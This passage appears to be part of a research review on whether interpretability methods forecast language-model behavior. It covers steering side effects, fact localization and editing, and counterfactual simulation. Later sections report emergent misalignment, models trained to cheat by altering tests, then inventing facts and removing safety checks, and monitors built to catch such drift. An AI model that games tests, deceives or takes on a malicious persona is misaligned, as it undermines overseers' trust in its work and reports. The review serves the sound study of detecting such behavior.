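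Stability differed far more between models than between the selected groups. One plausible reason is that the models had different numbers of layers left after the edit. Pythia, where stability was highest, had only one, compared with four in GPT-2, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. With fewer layers left, the effect has fewer chances to depend on context. The models also differ in size, training and autoencoder, so this comparison can't isolate the cause.

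### Why the best predictor changes

The most informative statistic varied by model. In GPT-2, crowding correlated best with the number of features disturbed, at 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the direct footprint correlated best with that number, at 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, the strongest relationship was between stability and the length of the vector the encoder uses to detect the feature, at 0.35.

Some of this follows from how the autoencoders represent features. In the Llama autoencoder, the directions differ in length, so adding one unit of a long direction is a larger edit than adding one unit of a short one. Length correlated with the size of the effect at 0.73 in that autoencoder. In the other three, all directions have nearly the same length, so length can't predict the effect. Crowding was also about twice as high in GPT-2 and Pythia as in Gemma, which may make it more informative in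 those two models. Because there are only four models, Duan treats these differences as context rather than a tested explanation.

Changing the autoencoder can change the results even when the model stays the same. When Duan replaced Llama's autoencoder with one that had four times as many features, the forecasts still beat the baselines. But the selected features were now better on stability, not on collateral, and only when the selection used the direct footprint.

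Duan had to fit a new regression for each model, using features whose side effects the study had already measured by steering. This suggests that crowding doesn't cause side effects in the same way in every model. The regression can forecast a new feature's side effects before anyone steers it, but a new model or autoencoder requires steering some features first. The study doesn't compare its forecasts with an obvious alternative, a short trial of each feature on a few passages.

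The first-order formula offers a more direct test of the mechanism. A steered direction should disturb a later feature j when

|α · (∇φⱼ(h) · d)| > 0.05

where φⱼ is the activity of that feature. Counting the features that meet this condition would forecast the collateral spread without any fitted coefficients, and the same rule would apply to every model. Crowding and the direct footprint are only rough substitutes for these gradients, which could explain why their usefulness varies. Duan uses the formula to motivate the choice of statistics, but does not test whether it forecasts the measured side effects.

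## Does knowing where a fact is stored predict where to edit it?

Researchers can edit a model's weights instead of steering it, for example to make it say that the Space Needle is in Paris. If they know which layer stores the fact, editing that layer should work better than editing others. They can test this prediction by making the same edit in different layers and comparing the model's answers.

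### Causal tracing and the edits it motivated

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
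3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer.

The tracing effect is the resulting gain for the correct answer:

effect = P(correct answer | noise, one activation restored) − P(correct answer | noise)

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. MLP contributions at that token accounted for most of this, restoring up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding stored information about it, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

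They then designed an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), around this account. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table. An input vector k represents the subject, and the output Wk holds facts about it. The researchers search for an output v that would make the model say "Paris", then change the matrix so that k produces v:

W′ = W + a·bᵀ, with W′k = v

For any other input x, the edit changes the output by (b·x)·a. ROME chooses b to keep this change small for typical inputs. Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a set of false facts they compiled. The edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer still had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing.

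When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer, the edits carried over best to rephrased prompts around layer 18, close to where the tracing effect peaked. They presented this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts. But both peaks come from averaging over many facts, so they don't show that tracing one fact reveals the best layer for editing it. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well, in which case the exact layer within that range should hardly matter.

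### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the prediction on individual facts. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could complete correctly. Many of the facts had their largest tracing effect outside the layers that researchers usually edit. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by

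rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both probabilities are for the false answer. If an edit raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

If editing works best where tracing locates the fact, a larger tracing effect at a layer should go with a higher rewrite score there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

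Tracing did little to predict whether edits would succeed on rephrased prompts. The choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Rephrased prompts are a useful test because success on the original prompts may have been too high for tracing to make a difference. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also found little connection when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset, or a tracing method that sets activations to zero, and when they looked only at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

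They then tried to restore the connection by changing the purpose of the edit. They tested each version with ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation with any of these four methods.

| Version of the task | Purpose of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
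|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model give a chosen false answer | 0.2 percentage points |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make the correct answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make the correct answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make it give the correct answer despite noise on the subject | 3.2 |

The gain was largest for fact forcing, which imitates causal tracing most closely but has little practical use. Even then, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. A researcher could find such a layer without any causal tracing, by editing a few facts at every layer and comparing the answers.

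The prediction depended on three premises:

1. Tracing shows which layers carry information about the fact.
2. The weights of those layers store the fact.
3. An edit works best on the weights that store the fact, because changes elsewhere can't override them as well.

The third premise failed. An edit to one layer could override information that the model had built up over five or ten other layers. Hase and colleagues don't reject the first premise, because they still consider tracing informative about where the model carries a fact. Their experiment can't confirm the second premise, because tracing restores activations and doesn't directly test what the weights store. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. This surprises them, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages the model. They leave the explanation to later work.

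### How a patch can use a dormant pathway

A possible explanation came from research on activation patching. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that replacing only the part of an activation that lies along one direction can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

This can happen in a layer with just two activation values, h₁ and h₂. Suppose h₁ is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B but has no effect on later layers. The second value, h₂, does affect later layers, but it is 0 on both prompts. Then h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant, so neither explains why the model treats the prompts differently.

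Now take the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The activations are (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and their components along d are 1/√2 and −1/√2. To patch from A into B, researchers add the difference, √2, along d:

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The patched activation has h₂ = 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and later layers respond to it. The patch has carried the difference in h₁ over into h₂. Patching h₁ alone, h₂ alone or the whole activation would not change the output. Unlike self-repair, which can hide a component's importance, this effect can make an unused component look important.

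Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position signal from the S-inhibition heads. DAS trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to the residual stream, which carries the signal, and to an MLP that contributes little to the task. The table shows the percentage of the correct name's lead that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name leads on average.

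| What the patch replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the original direction's effect was not evidence that the MLP had learned to carry the signal. Such directions are probably common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's activations have no effect on its output.

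The same reasoning applies to ROME. Makelov and colleagues found that between layers 20 and 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction in the MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. The edit still serves its purpose of changing the model, but its success doesn't show where the fact was stored.

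### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that a direction the model really uses can also have a large disconnected part, because a model's activations need not avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore.

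Their example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, it computes three hidden values and then an output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Everyone agrees that h₃ carries the signal. Patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raised the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect, so the test seemed to reject a correct explanation.

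However, the 20% depends on the length of the remaining vector. If it is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore weakens the case made by Wu and colleagues, who expected it to help. The example doesn't support the test either, because the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 after the same treatment. A network with only one output can't distinguish the two directions in this way.

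Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. The MLP patch made GPT-2 prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a patch that removes nearly half of the correct name's lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. For factual recall, Wu and colleagues objected that the original experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction might not work for other pairs. This criticism of the patches is fair, but it doesn't affect the separate comparison with ROME.

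The two groups agree on much. Wu and colleagues reproduced the main pattern, in which the position signal is strong in the residual stream and nearly absent from the MLP. They also expect the effect in MLPs to be common, although they regard it as a fact about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS can find directions the model really uses, and recommend applying it to the residual stream and checking more than the final output. On either view, a successful patch predicts what the patched model will do but is not enough to predict how the unpatched model will behave on new inputs.

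### When locating a fact does help

An edit can change a model's answer to one prompt while leaving the old fact retrievable in another way. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished the MLPs that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. They expected causal tracing to favor the later components because these affect the output most directly. They predicted that if an edit changed only those components, the model would still reveal the old fact when the question's format changed, and that editing the lookup MLPs would prevent this.

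They tested the idea on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by editing which sport the models associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup MLPs, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned either those MLPs alone or an equally large set of components selected by causal tracing. Both groups of models were trained on the same prompt format, but only the edits to the lookup MLPs carried over well to a multiple-choice test. Those edits beat the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport.

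The researchers also retrained the edited models on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the old facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Editing random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole network also worked less well than editing the lookup MLPs, so the account improved on those simpler choices. In some tests, such as changing the sport of every basketball player to golf, most methods did about equally well. The prediction gets the middle grade for timing.

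These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who used tracing to choose the layer and mostly measured whether an edit changed the answer to a prompt. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old fact remained accessible, and they had a reason to expect a difference, based on their account of the steps.

Later results also depend on what researchers compare localization with. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing located neurons works better than editing randomly chosen ones. *CLUE* (2025) studies unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model, and finds that methods that changed only selected parts preserved the model's other abilities better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Neither comparison shows that searching separately for each fact works better than editing one well-chosen layer. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) finds that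 the same layer is best for most facts, and proposes using gradients to find it without trying every layer.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways to choose which layers to edit in Gemma 3, a model that accepts images. On its finer test of generalization, editing the last three layers scored 70.9, layers chosen by causal tracing scored 75.0, and layers chosen separately for each input scored 76.3. On the ordinary test, choosing layers for each input scored lowest, at 91.1, compared with 93.3 for causal tracing and 93.1 for the last three layers. Tracing therefore improved on the default of editing the last three layers, but the best fixed layer would be a stronger baseline.

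Whether localization helps may also depend on the kind of knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that it helps with factual knowledge because the MLPs involved tend to keep their roles during further training. Skills such as induction depend more on attention, and the components responsible for them can change while researchers train the model to forget.

All these studies lack an independent record of where the model stored the knowledge. Checking one localization method against another doesn't solve this, because both could be wrong. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids the problem by choosing which weights will store the information before training the model on it. Researchers can then check separately whether a method finds those weights and whether changing them removes the knowledge.

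## Predicting correctness on unfamiliar inputs and the results of fine-tuning

When researchers test a forecast by editing a model, they produce the behavior they are forecasting. An account of a model's internals might also support forecasts that need no edit, such as whether an answer is right or how further training will change the model's character. These forecasts rely on measuring an internal feature, which may help cause the behavior or may only be correlated with it.

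### Checking whether the usual steps took place

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used the steps behind a model's correct answers to predict which of its answers to unfamiliar inputs would be correct. One task is to name the country a city is in. In the paper's account, the model reads the city, retrieves the country, and writes the country's name.

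To find where the model holds the country, they trained directions with distributed alignment search, as Makelov and colleagues had for the indirect-object task. Each trial is an interchange intervention, which combines activations from two inputs. If the model processes "Lima" in one run and "Kyoto" in another, the researchers build

new activation = Lima's activation outside the trained directions + Kyoto's activation along them

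and put it into the Lima run. If the directions carry the country, the answer changes from "Peru" to "Japan".

Huang and colleagues then used these directions in a method they call counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model answers "Japan" when a question about Kyoto comes in an unfamiliar format. The researchers take the value of the country variable from that run and insert it into other inputs that the model is known to answer correctly. If the patched runs also answer "Japan", the original answer probably came from the country variable, and the method predicts that it is correct. With k verified inputs, they estimate

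P(y | v) ≈ (1/k) · [P(y | v, b₁) + P(y | v, b₂) + … + P(y | v, bₖ)]

where y is the answer, v is the value from the new input, and bᵢ is everything else in the i-th verified input. Averaging over many backgrounds shows how strongly the variable determines the answer by itself. A simpler version counts the share of patched runs that give the expected answer.

The prediction assumes that the model answers reliably only when it follows its usual steps. For example, a model that has just read two examples about cities in Suriname may say that Lima is in Suriname. If its country variable still holds Peru, the patched runs will answer "Peru", and the mismatch will reveal the error. But if the model has learned the wrong country for a city, the variable will hold the wrong country, every patched run will match the original answer, and the method will predict that the original answer is correct.

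### Five tasks and ten kinds of unfamiliar input

Huang and colleagues mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They made inputs unfamiliar by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer, and chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy.

| Task | What the model must do | Changes to the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Give the name that isn't repeated | Names in Chinese; reworded question |
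| Price | Say whether a price lies between two others | Another currency; typing errors |
| City | Name the country a city is in | Template in Japanese; examples from a single country |
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | New option labels; a distracting fifth option |
| Harry Potter | Pretend not to know the books | Longer passages; reworded question |

They compared methods by AUC-ROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

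The black-box baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. A second baseline was a probe trained on correct and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activation at the last prompt token. The probe uses the model's internals without requiring an explanation of what they do. The table gives AUC-ROC for five of the ten changes, with the best of four confidence measures in each row.

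| Change | Confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Distracting fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Part of its success depended on having a way to recognize an answer in the text. In the currency test, a version that scored only the first tokens of the output reached an AUC-ROC of 0.624, about the same as predicting from confidence.

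The mechanism helped much less on familiar inputs. Counterfactual simulation scored slightly below confidence on the exam questions (0.785 against 0.810) and below the probe on the price task (0.907 against 0.955). Its advantage appeared as conditions moved away from those the researchers had used to calibrate the methods. In the city task, they varied the country that the two worked examples came from. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence measure fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

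### Is the variable a mechanism or a correlate?

Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of probe, with the same method, on the variable in the account and on background features, which play no part in the described steps. The probe trained on the variable did better for seven of the ten changes. This difference supports the idea that features the model uses remain informative when other features don't.

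However, some features in early layers predicted correctness poorly even though patching them reliably changed the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

The account can also be very incomplete. For the exam questions, it covers how the model selects the position of an option, but not how it represents knowledge of subjects such as law or algebra. This may explain why the method's advantage was small there. The account is most complete for the price and indirect-object tasks, but a short program could check those answers directly. The method would be most useful for tasks in between, where researchers know the main steps but can't easily check the answers.

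Counterfactual simulation scores an answer the model has already given. Its prediction comes after the answer but before anyone checks it, so it gets the middle grade for timing. It does not predict the content of a wrong answer, whereas the addition circuits implied which digit would be wrong.

The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the results may make the method look more practical than it is. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time, and a threshold catches 80% of its errors while flagging 10% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 32 wrong ones and 96 correct ones, so three quarters of the warnings would be false. The method also requires a separate run of the model for each verified input.

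### Measuring training data along a trait direction

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's character as well as its skills. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent traits such as malice or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Researchers find a persona vector by comparing the model's activations on responses that show the trait with those on responses that don't.

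To forecast how a dataset will change a trait, Chen and colleagues compared its responses with those the model would have written itself. *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy* describes the procedure. The model first answers the prompts in the training data. The researchers then record a layer's activations while the model processes its own responses and the ones in the data, and compare the difference with the persona vector v. If v has length 1, the projection difference is

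average of (activation on training response − activation on own response) · v

If the training responses average 5 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own responses to the same prompts average 2, fine-tuning should make the model more sycophantic, because the difference is 3. Subtracting the model's own average removes the influence of the prompts. Any response to a request for a villain's speech might have a high value for malice, but training on it should change the model's character only if it is more malicious than the response the model would have given.

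Across eight fine-tuning datasets, greater similarity to the persona vector went with a larger increase in the trait after training. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic let you decode and direct an LLM's* calls the measure highly predictive. The measure also seems to add something to reading the data, which is the obvious black-box alternative. According to The Decoder, the method found examples in real conversations that promote malice, sycophancy or made-up facts, where the problem wasn't obvious to a person and a language model acting as a judge couldn't flag it.

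The forecast assumes that fine-tuning moves the model's activations toward those of the training responses, and that movement along the persona vector produces the trait. An experiment supports the second assumption. When Chen and colleagues added the vector during fine-tuning, the model largely stopped learning to move in that direction, apparently because the vector already supplied what training would otherwise have taught. The direction therefore has a causal role, but the forecast is still a correlate of future behavior and doesn't describe which parts of the network will change or by what steps.

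The forecast also requires the direction to keep representing the same trait as the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct model toward the corresponding traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit two open models, but leaves for future work the question of whether its map of their traits still holds after fine-tuning.

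### The toxic persona feature

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious responses to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated its cause. They produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, as well as on code.

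Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then measured how much each feature's average activity rose after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might draw out bad behavior. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases, steered the model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest was a feature the researchers labeled "toxic persona", which had the tenth-largest increase. It is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, the researchers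 limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent.

These results suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, one of many that the model learned to imitate during pretraining. Strengthening this character makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the loss. But the character also behaves badly in other ways, and the model takes on those behaviors too.

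Wang and colleagues found that the rise in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. They had used many of the same models to select the feature, which weakens this evidence. Models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples provided a better test. Misalignment appeared in the behavioral tests when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

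The feature therefore rose at a lower share of bad data than the behavioral test needed to detect anything. Each mixture produced a separate model, so this is not a comparison over time, and the researchers did not show that the model trained on 5% bad data would later misbehave. They also did not compare the feature with a larger behavioral test, which might have found rare bad responses in that model, or with an inspection of the data, which might have found the bad examples directly.

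A second case involved models trained to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by changing the tests that check their code. These models also scored 0% for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating version of GPT-4o than in a version trained without cheating. In other tests, the cheating version was more likely to invent facts, remove safety checks, and give confident answers that required tools it didn't have.

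The toxic persona feature would have been a useful warning here, but it can't explain all of these behaviors. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o increased the first two but not the third, claims about unavailable tools. Strengthening a separate deception feature did increase those claims. The toxic persona feature was therefore only correlated with them, though it can cause other kinds of misbehavior.

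### Where the persona account failed

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this work on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of the test prompts. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active.

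Steering again had strong effects. Steering with one jailbreak feature in the largest model, Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the 126 features the researchers selected by label could induce misalignment, while features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly shifted features almost never did.

Two expectations failed, however. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature rose during fine-tuning and how strong its steering effects were, though one might expect a correlation if fine-tuning causes misalignment by strengthening certain features. A feature's ability to induce misalignment also didn't predict how well weakening that feature would restore a misaligned model. Researchers can therefore use the size of a feature's rise to decide which features to examine, but not to infer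 what a feature does.

The other failed prediction concerns training data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features that induce misalignment. They found many texts about villains, domination and harmful behavior. If the persona account is complete, fine-tuning on these documents should strengthen the features and make the model misaligned.

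The first half of that forecast was correct. When the researchers fine-tuned models on the 1,000 documents that most activated each of 23 features, the targeted feature became more active in 21 cases. But the models did not become coherently misaligned. When the researchers used documents that a language model had cleaned up and paired with matching prompts, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and the model with that rate was also incoherent 32% of the time. Fine-tuning on the raw documents worked even less well, and the models often wrote text that resembled a web page instead of an answer.

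The researchers then had a language model write new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent answers 9.6% of the time. Pairs based on random documents produced misaligned answers 4.0% of the time. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but the effect also depended on the format or on some property of text written by a model. The prediction had wrongly assumed that increasing the feature's activation was enough to cause misalignment. The data may also have to connect the villainous character to the assistant's role, which stories on the web don't do.

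OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models and that reactivating them can restore good behavior. For many of them, weakening the feature in the original model causes only limited misalignment. A monitor that tracks only the toxic persona would miss the drop in these features' activity.

A fuller mechanism would also explain what activates these features. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads in several misaligned models and found that three positions were among the top five in every model. This is a first step toward identifying a circuit, but heads in the same position may do different things in different models.

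### Monitoring a model while it trains

A real early warning has to come during a training run. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor for this purpose from seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They extracted the directions from each model before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction:

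drift along trait t = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · dₜ

They fitted a regression on four datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. They then tested it on three other datasets with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training), it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms for 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.989. It did better than monitors based on random directions or autoencoder features.

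In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm no later than when behavioral tests crossed the same threshold. This figure includes alarms at the same checkpoint, so it doesn't show how much warning the monitor gives. The number of checkpoints also makes the test look harder than it was, because one of the three datasets didn't cause any misalignment in these models and supplied 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints.

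The seven numbers correlate with misalignment, but they need calibration. In two of the models, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the activations in almost the same overall direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. Distance alone wasn't reliable either. Two runs of the same Llama model moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full set of seven numbers distinguished them. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small added set, the distance reached its maximum within ten steps and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed.

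Another proposed warning sign, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, did worse. Earlier work had linked this turn to the onset of misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The turn appeared only in the first phase, and it did not consistently track the model's behavior.

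They also found that comparing good and bad training data can be misleading if the two differ in other ways. At first, their model recovered after only 40 good examples and was then hard to misalign again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. An internal measurement fitted to the original data could have reflected answer length instead of quality.

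Some forecasts and precautions don't require internal measurements. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and its severity correlated with model size at 0.67. This seems to conflict with Vetter and colleagues, who produced misalignment in all four of their smaller models, though the two studies may differ in their data and in what they count as consistent. In most cases, the models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the task performance. To be useful, an internal monitor would have to improve on early stopping.

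Developers have begun to use related tools to assess new models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a report published with the model in 2026, Anthropic experimented with autoencoder features and attribution graphs as practical ways to investigate the model's behavior.
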